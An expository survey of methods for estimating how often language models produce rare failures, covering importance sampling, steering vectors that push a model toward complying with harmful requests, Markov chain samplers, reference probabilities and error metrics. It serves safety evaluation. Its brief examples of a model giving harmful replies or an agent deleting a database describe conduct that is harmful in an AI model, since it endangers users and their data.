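# Reference probabilities and autorater labels in the evaluation of rare language-model failures

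## Rare failures, event definitions and reference probabilities

Rare-event estimation for language models measures how often a model produces a specified kind of output that is too uncommon to appear in ordinary testing. The outputs of most interest are failures, such as instructions for a weapon, a leaked private address, or a command that deletes a database. Several methods now produce such estimates, and judging them requires cases in which the correct probability is already known from another source.

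Very small failure probabilities matter because deployed models receive so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and so produces one harmful reply a day on average. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, though the paper's footnote treats the two figures as the same.) *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which the same failure would occur about 2,500 times a day. Evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out. A test of 1,000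 queries has about a 0.1% chance of showing a one-in-a-million failure even once, so a clean result is nearly as likely from a model that fails thousands of times a day as from one that never fails.

### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, one run of the network (a forward pass) yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, a program draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities along the way:

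$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the output. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.05 and 0.001, the three-token output has probability $10^{-5}$. Any particular long text is therefore extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. A failure is rare when all the texts that count as that failure have a small total probability.

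The probability of a failure also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens when it draws them. At temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model's replies to one prompt and saw no harmful replies at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. A failure probability is therefore specific to a combination of model, prompt, temperature and maximum length.

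The base model is the fixed model whose failure probability is being estimated. Elsewhere, the term usually means a model that has not yet been trained as an assistant, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also use it for a finished assistant or agent. A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model.

### Events, indicators and autoraters

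An event is a yes-or-no property of an output, such as "contains this token" or "is harmful". Its indicator, written $\Phi(y)$, is 1 when output $y$ has the property and 0 otherwise. For a fixed prompt, the event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that have the property:

$$\mu = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\Phi(y)$$

The property that defines the event may come from a continuous measurement. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the event as some observable quantity of the text falling in a given set. Liu and colleagues define it as a learned score for toxicity or harm reaching a threshold.

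Nazeri and colleagues mention computing the indicator with a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) adds tools that scan code for known weaknesses, and language models used as judges, provided the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. A language model that labels or scores outputs is called an autorater, LLM judge or grader. Autoraters can give formal definitions to a wide range of events. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies theoretical questions in AI alignment, gives the example of "the model writes buggy code", which can be defined as occurring when GPT-4 is asked whether the code contains bugs and its response ends in yes.

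Under this stipulation, however, the estimate measures how often GPT-4 answers yes, which matches the frequency of buggy code only to the extent that GPT-4 is right about bugs. An autorater can be wrong when it stands in for a human judgement of harm, but not when its answer defines the event, and the same program can be used in either way. Wadhwa and colleagues accept this limit on their own guarantees, because harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Every evaluation therefore uses some decidable test, and its results hold relative to that test.

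### Random inputs and random outputs

Chance can enter through the choice of input or the sampling of the output. In the experiments in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), it enters only through the input. Wu and Hilton ran small models at temperature 0 on random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or words in capitals after "He screamed:", and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's most likely next token. Each input determines the output, so the outputs they studied are rare because few inputs lead to them.

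Angell and colleagues held the prompt fixed and let the output vary. They gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety benchmark to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. In both cases, an autorater judged whether the replies were harmful.

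Whether a model fails in deployment depends on both which query it receives and which output is sampled. Jones and colleagues combine the two using a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random output for that query shows the behaviour. If query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and each of $n$ queries gets one random output, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$. An overall failure rate of one in a million could mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails once in a million tries. The expected number of failures is the same, but in the first case a user who discovers the bad query can reproduce the failure at will, and the overall rate depends heavily on who is asking. One reason Wu and Hilton give for their work is that inputs that are very rare in training can become common once somebody looks for them.

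### Naive Monte Carlo and importance sampling

Naive Monte Carlo estimates $\mu$ by drawing $N$ rollouts from the base model and reporting the fraction in which the event occurs. The estimate is right on average, but observing a single occurrence takes about $1/\mu$ rollouts, and with far fewer the estimate is almost always zero. Wu and Hilton note that such a zero cannot be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

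Importance sampling draws instead from a second distribution $q$, the proposal, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the substitution by weighting each sample:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i), \qquad y_i \sim q$$

Suppose a base model has only two possible outputs, a harmful one with probability 0.001 and a harmless one with probability 0.999. In 1,000 ordinary rollouts, the expected number of harmful outputs is one, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Now suppose the samples come from a proposal that produces the harmful output half the time. Each harmful sample gets the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each harmless sample contributes nothing. If 520 of 1,000 samples are harmful, the estimate is 520 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00104, and if 480 are harmful, it is 0.00096. With the proposal, 1,000 samples typically give an estimate within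 a few per cent of the true probability.

Language models suit the technique because forward passes give both $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ for any sampled text. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) applied it to neural sequence models in general and reported a sixfold reduction in variance over naive sampling for the same amount of computation. For harmful replies, Angell and colleagues build the proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it more likely to comply, whereas Yang and colleagues adjust the model's weights. Liu and colleagues sample from the base model instead of a proposal. Partway through generation, they copy unfinished outputs that look likely to end in the event and drop some of the others, using weights to keep the estimate correct on average.

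Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning right on average over many repetitions, if the proposal can produce every output that belongs to the event and has nonzero probability under the base model. This is a weak assurance because, in a real model, an event may occur through a vast number of different texts. A proposal that seldom produces some of the likelier ones will usually underestimate the event's probability, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

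### Reference probabilities

Checking for such errors requires a test set in which each item is an event with a known probability under a particular language model. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, it tests the estimator rather than the model. One item from Yang and colleagues consists of GPT-2 Small (an early OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters), the prompt "Once upon a time", a length of fifty tokens, and the event that the token "Sorceress" appears. The probability of this event is $6.12 \times 10^{-5}$, and an estimator does well if its estimate is close to that. The event need not be harmful, because the test measures only the estimator's accuracy. A benchmark's answers usually stay the same for every model, but these reference probabilities all change with a new base model or temperature.

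A reference probability is the value used to check a method's estimate. It comes from a source independent of the method under test, and the size of its error is known. Reference probabilities vary widely in quality and can be divided into four grades by how well the true probability is known.

A single forward pass gives the exact probability of a given string, however improbable the string is. Jones and colleagues wanted to know how readily a model would explain how to make chlorine gas, so they computed the probability of one particular sentence on the subject. They note that this probability may not reflect the actual likelihood of useful instructions. A model could give the same instructions in countless other wordings.

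Adding up all of those ways is impossible in general. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of length ten. A machine that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than $10^{21}$ years. Partial sums are feasible and give proven bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues explore the most likely outputs first and count everything unexplored as undecided. For one 4-billion-parameter model continuing toxic prompts, with outputs of at most 32 tokens, their lower and upper bounds on the probability of a non-toxic continuation averaged 0.684 and 0.908. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful outputs and add up the probabilities of the ones they find, which can prove that the total probability is at least, say, $4 \times 10^{-7}$ even when ordinary sampling produced no harmful outputs. Such bounds can show that an estimate outside them is wrong, but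 they are usually too loose to show which of two estimates inside them is better.

Some events have a structure that allows a shortcut with a small, measurable error. To estimate the probability that a single token appears, Yang and colleagues add up the probabilities the model assigns to that token at each step, so every rollout contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. With about a million rollouts per setting, they obtained reference probabilities with relative standard errors (the standard error divided by the quantity itself) of 0.74% for the rarest reported token in GPT-2 Small and 1.32% for the rarest in Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. Both tokens have probabilities of a few in a billion or less.

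Where no shortcut exists, a reference probability has to be estimated by brute force, by counting occurrences in a very large number of ordinary samples. Wu and Hilton used $2^{32}$ random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each combination of model and input distribution. In a sample of that size, a token with probability $10^{-5}$ would occur about 43,000 times, but one with probability $10^{-9}$, the bottom of their range, would occur only about four times. Other references rest on few occurrences even at much higher probabilities. One of Liu and colleagues' reference values, $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, comes from 13 occurrences in 1,048,576 samples. Yang and colleagues had to count how often a simple classifier flagged a text as profane, and their error reached 17.7% at a probability of $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$.

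Counting harmful replies cannot measure probabilities far below one over the number of samples. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per query for their references, so a single harmful reply corresponds to $10^{-4}$, and a query with no harmful reply might have a true probability of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-12}$. An estimator may give the correct figure for such a query, but the count cannot confirm it.

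### Realistic, rare and verifiable

A good test event would be realistic (resembling a failure people worry about), too rare to estimate by ordinary sampling, and verifiable, with a trustworthy reference probability. Yang and colleagues remark that building events with all three qualities would be a research topic in itself. Existing test events tend to have two of the three.

Token events are rare and verifiable, but ARC concedes that a developer worried about one specific token could block it with a filter. The failures that matter probably involve long stretches of text or a series of actions in the world. Harmful replies to harmful requests are more realistic, and one can verify their probability by counting as long as they are fairly common. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' reference probabilities for three categories of such replies range from 0.25% to 3.8%, which is not rare. An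 agent deleting important data once in a billion runs would be a realistic and rare failure, but nobody has a reference probability for it.

The token shortcut works because the model outputs, at every step, the probability of the token that defines the event. It outputs no such probability for "this reply would help a poisoner", a property of the whole text that many different texts share and that a reader has to recognise. The only general way to estimate the probability of such an event is to sample rollouts and count the failures. Yang and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly $10^{11}$ rollouts for a relative standard error of 10% at a probability of $10^{-9}$. If the reader is an autorater, it must also label each of those rollouts, and even a tiny false-positive rate on the harmless ones could produce more false alarms than there are true failures.

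Yang and colleagues chose verifiability because their contribution is an algorithm. They argue that token events preserve the difficulty of building a proposal, since a token can appear at many positions after many different beginnings and the proposal must cover them all. This is a reasonable defence of using token events to test sampling. The events are weaker evidence about realistic failures, because they also provide an unusually good guide for the search, which can move towards the event by raising the target token's probability. Finding a comparable guide for an agent's destructive behaviour is a separate problem, and Yang and colleagues identify the lack of verifiable ground truth as the obstacle to evaluating their method on complex real-world failures.

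## Why an estimator needs an outside reference, and how its error is scored

An estimate of a rare failure's probability usually comes with an error bar computed from the same samples. Both can be wrong if the estimator almost never samples the outputs that would correct the estimate. Counting failures in ordinary rollouts avoids this problem, but it takes a very large number of rollouts.

### The cost of counting

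Call a rollout in which the event occurs a hit. For one ordinary rollout, the indicator is 1 with probability $\mu$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$. Averaging $N$ independent rollouts divides the variance by $N$. The square root of the result is the standard error, and dividing that by $\mu$ gives the relative standard error of naive Monte Carlo:

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}}$$

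For a rare event, $1-\mu$ is practically 1, so the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$, where $N\mu$ is the expected number of hits. An error of 10% requires 100 expected hits, and an error of 1% requires 10,000. At $\mu = 10^{-9}$, 100 expected hits require $10^{11}$ rollouts. Yang and colleagues measured 0.0046 seconds for one ten-token rollout of GPT-2 Small on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that rate, $10^{11}$ rollouts would take about 15 years. For Gemma-2, at 0.05 seconds per rollout, they would take about 160 years.

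This error depends only on $N$ and $\mu$, not on how many ways the event can happen or whether anyone knows what they are. A large count can therefore serve as a reference for faster methods, whose errors do depend on these things.

### Unbiased and usually far too low

The error of importance sampling depends on the proposal. Let $r$ be the probability that a sample from it is a hit. Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into a part due to event scarcity and a part due to uneven weights. Divided by $\mu^2$, their formula is:

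$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu})}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

The scarcity term, $(1-r)/r$, is the naive Monte Carlo formula with $r$ in place of $\mu$. It falls to 1 when half the samples are hits. The quantity $D$ compares how the two models divide their probability among the different ways the event can happen. Writing $p(y \mid \mathcal{E})$ and $q(y \mid \mathcal{E})$ for the probability of output $y$ among the hits of the base model and of the proposal,

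$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid \mathcal{E})}\left[\left(\frac{p(y \mid \mathcal{E})}{q(y \mid \mathcal{E})} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

$D$ is a chi-square divergence. It enters the variance because a hit $y$ has the weight $\frac{\mu}{r} \cdot \frac{p(y \mid \mathcal{E})}{q(y \mid \mathcal{E})}$. The mean square of the samples' contributions is therefore $\frac{\mu^2}{r}(1 + D)$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ gives the variance. $D$ is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every output in $\mathcal{E}$ by the same factor, and it can be very large if the proposal gives too little probability to an output that accounts for much of $\mu$.

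Suppose an agent can delete a database with either a shell command or a database query, but a researcher's proposal has learned only the shell command.

| Output | Base model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by shell command | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Deletion by database query | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ | 0.9 |
| No deletion | 0.999999 | 0.499999 | contributes nothing |

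The true probability of a deletion is $10^{-6}$. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 500 are deletions by shell command, and together they give an estimate of about $10^{-7}$, a tenth of the true value. There is a 0.1% chance that the samples include a deletion by query. When one appears, it alone adds $0.9/1{,}000 = 9 \times 10^{-4}$, which makes the estimate about 900 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, since its average over many repetitions is $0.999 \times 10^{-7} + 0.001 \times 9 \times 10^{-4}$, which is very close to $10^{-6}$. But about 999 out of 1,000 such runs will give an estimate about ten times too low.

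In the variance formula, the scarcity term is 1 and $D$ is about 405,000, which gives a relative standard error of about 28 (2,800%) for 1,000 samples. Naive Monte Carlo has a relative standard error of about 32 for the same number of samples. By this measure, the proposal is hardly better, even though it produces the event in half of its samples rather than once in a million. A proposal that gave the shell command probability 0.05 and the query 0.45 would preserve the base model's ratio of one to nine. It would also produce the event half the time, but its relative standard error would be 3%.

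Real proposals can neglect outputs in ways that are harder to notice, because a text's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If a proposal makes each of the 50 tokens in some text 20% less likely than the base model does, the text's weight is $1.25^{50}$, or about 70,000. Training can also make the neglect worse. Yang and colleagues point out that raising the probability of the hits found first can lower the probability of others, which then become harder to find in later batches.

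They illustrated the effect with a proposal they had trained to make GPT-2 Small produce the token " connect", and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was smallest for the event that " connect" appears. It grew when they widened the event so that other tokens also counted, because the proposal had not learned to produce those tokens and so covered only part of the event. The error also grew when they required other tokens in addition to " connect". They describe these results as preliminary.

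### Why internal checks miss the error

A researcher who doubts an importance-sampling estimate will usually look at the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. For $n$ hits with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the effective sample size as a share of $n$ is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i w_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to $1/n$ if one weight is far larger than the rest. With unlimited samples it would converge to $1/(1+D)$, but in a finite run it can be high even when $D$ is large. In a typical run of the database example, every hit is a shell command with the same weight, so the ratio is exactly 1, although its long-run value is about 0.0000025. The error bar computed from the same run is about 3%.

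Another common check is whether the weights of all the samples, including the harmless ones, average 1. Here they do, to within a few per cent, because the missing query accounts for less than a millionth of the base model's total probability.

$D$ is largest when important outputs have very little probability under the proposal, and those outputs are the least likely to appear in a sample used to estimate $D$. In a toy example from Yang and colleagues, most batches miss the neglected part of the event, so their estimates of $D$ are far too low. The paper warns that the effective sample size cannot certify coverage, and its method uses that measure only to adjust the strength of a penalty during training.

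Estimators that use Markov chains have their own checks. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses a sampler that repeatedly cuts the current text at a random position, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours more extreme scores. After enough steps, a chain should visit texts in proportions that can be reweighted to estimate probabilities under the base model. The usual test of whether the chains have run long enough is the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. A value near 1 means that the chains agree, and the paper discards samples with a value of 1.1 or more. But chains also agree when they have all stayed in the same region and missed others. The paper's other error estimates, which come from resampling the chains and from halving their length, also use only texts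 that the chains visited.

Yang and colleagues tested this sampler on five events with known probabilities. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in ten tokens of GPT-2 Small's output. They guided the sampler with the target token's average log-probability and used 128,000 texts per estimate, of which 6,090 were ordinary samples and the rest came from ten chains at each of ten guidance strengths. The sampler did reasonably well on the two more common events, estimating $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ for a true probability of $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ and $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ for a true probability of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. For the other three, with probabilities of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$, it recorded no hits and returned zero. Yang and colleagues note that chains can fail in this way while passing the Gelman–Rubin test.

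They were testing a rival to their own method, and they fixed the guidance strengths in advance instead of tuning them for each event. Stronger guidance might have reached rarer tokens. The result is therefore little evidence about the limits of chain sampling, but it does show that chains can agree with each other and still miss the event completely. An estimate of zero at least looks suspicious, whereas a chain that had found only one of two ways for the event to happen would return a plausible number.

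*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) provides evidence of that subtler failure. It introduces an estimator called GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting) for Wu and Hilton's setting, in which only the input is random. GA-AMLS works with the model's internal activations instead of text. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors, keeps roughly the 40% closest to producing the target token, copies these to restore the number to 2,000, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the cutoff for that 40%. It repeats this until the survivors produce the token, then multiplies the surviving fractions to estimate the probability.

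The random moves form Markov chains, and the chains appeared to work properly. The share of moves accepted stayed close to its target of 57%, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. In the runs that Parulekar and Liu displayed, the correlation between successive scores faded on a scale of 9 to 13 steps, and the method allowed 900 steps at each threshold. They also ran the estimator five times on each of 264 tokens, and the repeated runs gave similar estimates that were sometimes wrong by a factor of 1,000. Within each combination of model and input type, the median spread between runs on the same token was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the spread of the errors across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude.

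Parulekar and Liu attribute these failures mainly to the simplified distribution that they fitted to the activations and that the chains sample from. When they gave it the thin tails of a Gaussian, the estimates for 11 of 12 tokens on one type of input (hexadecimal strings) were at least 1,000 times too low. With their default heavier tails, this happened for 1 of the 12. Chain diagnostics test whether a chain is sampling its intended distribution, which these chains were. Only the reference probabilities showed that this distribution differed from the model's.

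### References with few or no hits

A reference obtained by counting has a known error, but it can also be misleading when hits are few. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 rollouts per query. If a query has a $10^{-4}$ probability of producing a harmful reply, that many rollouts give one hit on average, and the chance of getting none is $(1 - 10^{-4})^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%.

A reference of zero is awkward on a logarithmic scale, because the ratio of the estimate to the reference is undefined. Angell and colleagues left out the queries with a reference of zero when they compared their estimates with brute force. This removes the references that were too low and keeps those that were, on average, too high. At $\mu = 10^{-4}$, the references that remain average $10^{-4}/0.632$, which is 1.58 times the true value. In general, dropping the zeros inflates the average of the rest by a factor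 of

$$\frac{1}{1 - (1-\mu)^N}$$

The distortion is much worse for rarer events. Suppose 100 queries each have a probability of $10^{-5}$, and a single hit gives a reference of $10^{-4}$. Every nonzero reference is then at least ten times too high. Only about ten queries will have one, and the other 90 will drop out of the comparison. On those ten, an estimator that was exactly right would appear to be at least ten times too low, and one that was always ten times too high would look almost perfect.

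Even without any exclusions, a reference probability based on a handful of hits is imprecise. Angell and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a reference of $10^{-3}$ based on ten hits, which has a 95% confidence interval from $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$ (a misprint in their footnote makes the upper limit ten times smaller). With a single hit, the interval runs from $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$, a more than 200-fold range. With no hits, the 95% upper limit is about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

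Any rule that selects events by their counts has a similar effect. Wu and Hilton included a token in their tests only if it had at least five hits in their $2^{32}$ random inputs. A token with a true probability of $5 \times 10^{-10}$ has about a 7% chance of reaching five hits, and if it does, its reference is more than twice the true value. Parulekar and Liu, who use the same references, report that the references have a relative standard error of 48% for a probability of $10^{-9}$, 15% for $10^{-8}$ and 4.8% for $10^{-7}$.

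Researchers can avoid the selection effect by using half of the rollouts to choose the events and the other half to compute the references, keeping any references that are zero. They can then check for overall bias by comparing the predicted total number of hits with the actual total, even if most individual counts are zero. For example, if 100 queries each have a probability of $10^{-5}$ and each gets 10,000 fresh rollouts, an accurate estimator will predict ten hits in total.

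### Relative squared error

Once a reference is available, the evaluator has to choose how to score each error. The most familiar measure for rare events is the relative squared error, $(\hat{\mu}/\mu - 1)^2$. For an unbiased estimator, its expected value is the square of the relative standard error, so it can be calculated from the variance formulas.

In practice, relative squared error penalizes underestimates lightly. An estimate of zero, which implies that the failure never happens, has an error of 1, the same as an estimate twice the true value. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 81, and one 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. If an estimator is nearly always too low and very occasionally far too high, the rare overestimates account for nearly all of its true average error, and a limited number of test runs will probably include none of them.

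In the database example, the true average is about 810. In a test with 100 repetitions, there is a 90% chance that every run misses the database query, in which case the measured average is about 0.81. The theoretical figure for naive Monte Carlo with the same number of samples is 1,000. A researcher who compared 0.81 with 1,000 would report an improvement of more than 1,200-fold, but the real improvement in variance is 1.23-fold.

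Yang and colleagues found this pattern in practice. One event they examined, with a probability of about $10^{-10}$, was the appearance of TheNitrome, an odd string that is a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Their estimates for it were the worst of the set, widely scattered and mostly too low. Yet by relative squared error, these estimates improved on naive Monte Carlo more than those for any other event they plotted. They also construct an example in which relative squared error ranks two estimators one way with a million repetitions and the other way with about a hundred.

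### Errors measured as ratios

The alternatives use the ratio of the estimate to the truth, so a tenfold error counts the same at $10^{-5}$ as at $10^{-9}$. The simplest is squared log error, $(\log_{10}(\hat{\mu}/\mu))^2$. It scores an estimate ten times too high the same as one ten times too low, and it is infinite when the estimate is zero.

Yang and colleagues use the absolute log error, $|\log_{10}(\hat{\mu}/\mu)|$, and report its 95th percentile over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that at least 95% of the runs came within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero has infinite error. In the database example, the value is slightly above 1, which correctly reflects that the typical run is ten times too low. The size of the errors in the worst 5% of runs doesn't affect the measure, so it would not show the rare estimates that are 900 times too high. This is sensible for a measure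 of typical accuracy, but a good score does not imply a small variance.

The measure also sets an easier target than a 10% relative standard error. Naive Monte Carlo needs about three expected hits, or $3/\mu$ rollouts, to come within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, because the main way it misses is by getting no hits. At a probability of $\mu = 10^{-9}$, that is $3 \times 10^9$ rollouts, compared with $10^{11}$ for a 10% relative standard error.

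Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from speech processing:

$$D_{\text{IS}}(\mu, \hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mu}{\hat{\mu}} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat{\mu}} - 1$$

The loss is zero when the estimate is right. For large errors, it grows in proportion to the factor of error if the estimate is too low, but only with the logarithm of that factor if the estimate is too high. An estimate 100 times too low has a loss of 94, and one 100 times too high has a loss of 3.6.

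Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss partly because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a researcher who is unsure of a probability minimizes the expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about it. Suppose the evidence makes a failure equally likely to have a probability of $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-5}$. The chance of a failure on the next rollout is the mean of the two, $5.05 \times 10^{-4}$, and reporting this mean gives the smallest expected Itakura–Saito loss. Expected squared log error is smallest for a report of $10^{-4}$, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, so a researcher minimizing it would understate the chance of a failure about fivefold. Wu and Hilton also report squared log error, which they note is not proper, and their results are qualitatively the same.

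### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu wanted a loss that stays finite for estimates of zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They call theirs the shifted-power Bregman loss:

$$B(\mu, \hat{\mu}) = \int_{\mu}^{\hat{\mu}} (t - \mu)(t + \varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The integral runs from the true value to the estimate and adds up the distance from the truth along the way. The factor $(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}$ gives more weight to smaller values of $t$, and only an underestimate passes through values below the truth. Raising $\alpha$ therefore penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the factor finite at $t = 0$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\alpha = 0$ gives half the squared error, and $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss.

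To combine events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by $\mu^{\alpha - 2 - \gamma}$ and take the average. With $\gamma = 0$, a given ratio of estimate to truth has nearly the same loss at every rarity, and a positive $\gamma$ adds weight to the rarest events. When $\alpha = 1.5$, tenfold overestimates and underestimates have the same loss. The table below compares the losses for a single estimate, ignoring $\varepsilon$ except in the row for zero.

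| Estimate ÷ true value | Relative squared error | Squared log error | Itakura–Saito loss | Shifted-power loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | infinite | infinite | finite, depends on $\varepsilon$ |
| 1/100 | 0.98 | 4 | 94 | 16.2 |
| 1/10 | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 81 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9,801 | 4 | 3.6 | 16.2 |

The finite loss for an estimate of zero is partly a matter of convention. With the value of $\varepsilon$ that Parulekar and Liu use for $\alpha = 1.5$, this loss is about 30 for an event with probability $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 for one with probability $10^{-5}$. When they varied $\varepsilon$ over four orders of magnitude, the losses of methods that often return zero changed steeply, but their main comparison, between two methods that rarely return zero, was stable over nearly the whole range.

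Their claim that the loss is proper also needs qualifying, because it holds only for a single event before weighting. They argue that the weights do no harm, since the weighted average is still smallest when every estimate equals the truth. That is correct, but the weights do matter when the truth is uncertain, which is when a proper scoring rule is useful. In the example with probabilities of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-5}$, the weighted loss with $\alpha = 1.5$ is smallest for an estimate of $10^{-4}$, the same understatement that minimizes squared log error. Any loss that penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, at every true probability, has this property. The Itakura–Saito loss avoids it by being asymmetric.

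### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu used their loss to compare GA-AMLS with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), one of Wu and Hilton's methods. QLD splits each sampled activation into two parts and recombines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. QLD seldom returns zero, but it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates. The table gives their average losses over eight types of input, with $\gamma = 0$. Lower is better, and losses for different values of $\alpha$ are not on the same scale.

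| Model | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss on two of the models and roughly ties on the third. When underestimates are penalized more heavily, QLD has the lowest loss on all three by a wide margin, even though the estimates are the same. At $\alpha = 2$, a single estimate that is 1,000 times too low can have a loss of about 990. Each type of input has 256 tokens, so one such estimate can add almost 4 to the average loss for that type, which is about half of QLD's average loss on the one-layer model. The right-hand columns therefore mostly reflect how often each method severely underestimates a probability,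 and are a poor measure of its typical accuracy.

The ranking also depends on which events the evaluator keeps. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$, particularly on the two-layer model. Its advantage there is largest among tokens with 5 to 19 hits, where its loss is 18 and QLD's is 108. Among tokens with 2,000 hits or more, QLD has the lower loss, 15 against 89. GA-AMLS still leads on all three models for tokens with 50 to 199 hits, whose references have errors of at most about 14%, so noise in the references is too small to explain its lead among rare tokens.

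Parulekar and Liu recommend $\alpha = 1.5$ for comparing methods, about 2 for overseeing a product, and between 3 and 6 for an audit of catastrophic risks, where more false alarms are tolerable if fewer failures are missed. Stating $\alpha$ explicitly is better than using a loss whose asymmetry readers may not notice. But an author may be able to change which method scores best by choosing a different $\alpha$, so a comparison is more convincing if it fixes $\alpha$ in advance or reports several values, as theirs does.

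### Adjusting estimates before scoring them

The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined for an estimate of zero, and several of Wu and Hilton's methods often returned zero, so they replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ before scoring it. They chose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss, separately for each method and type of input. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with values fitted to the other tokens.

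Parulekar and Liu object that this procedure uses the true probabilities to improve the estimates, and that nobody would have those probabilities when estimating an unknown risk. The adjustment can hide serious faults. If a method's estimates are always ten times too low, setting $a = 10$ and $c = 1$ makes them perfect. If a method returns zero for every token, the transformation turns all its estimates into $b$, the best constant guess. The adjusted loss measures how well a method's outputs track the true probabilities after calibration. This is reasonable to measure in early research on methods, but it does not show how far the original estimates can be trusted.

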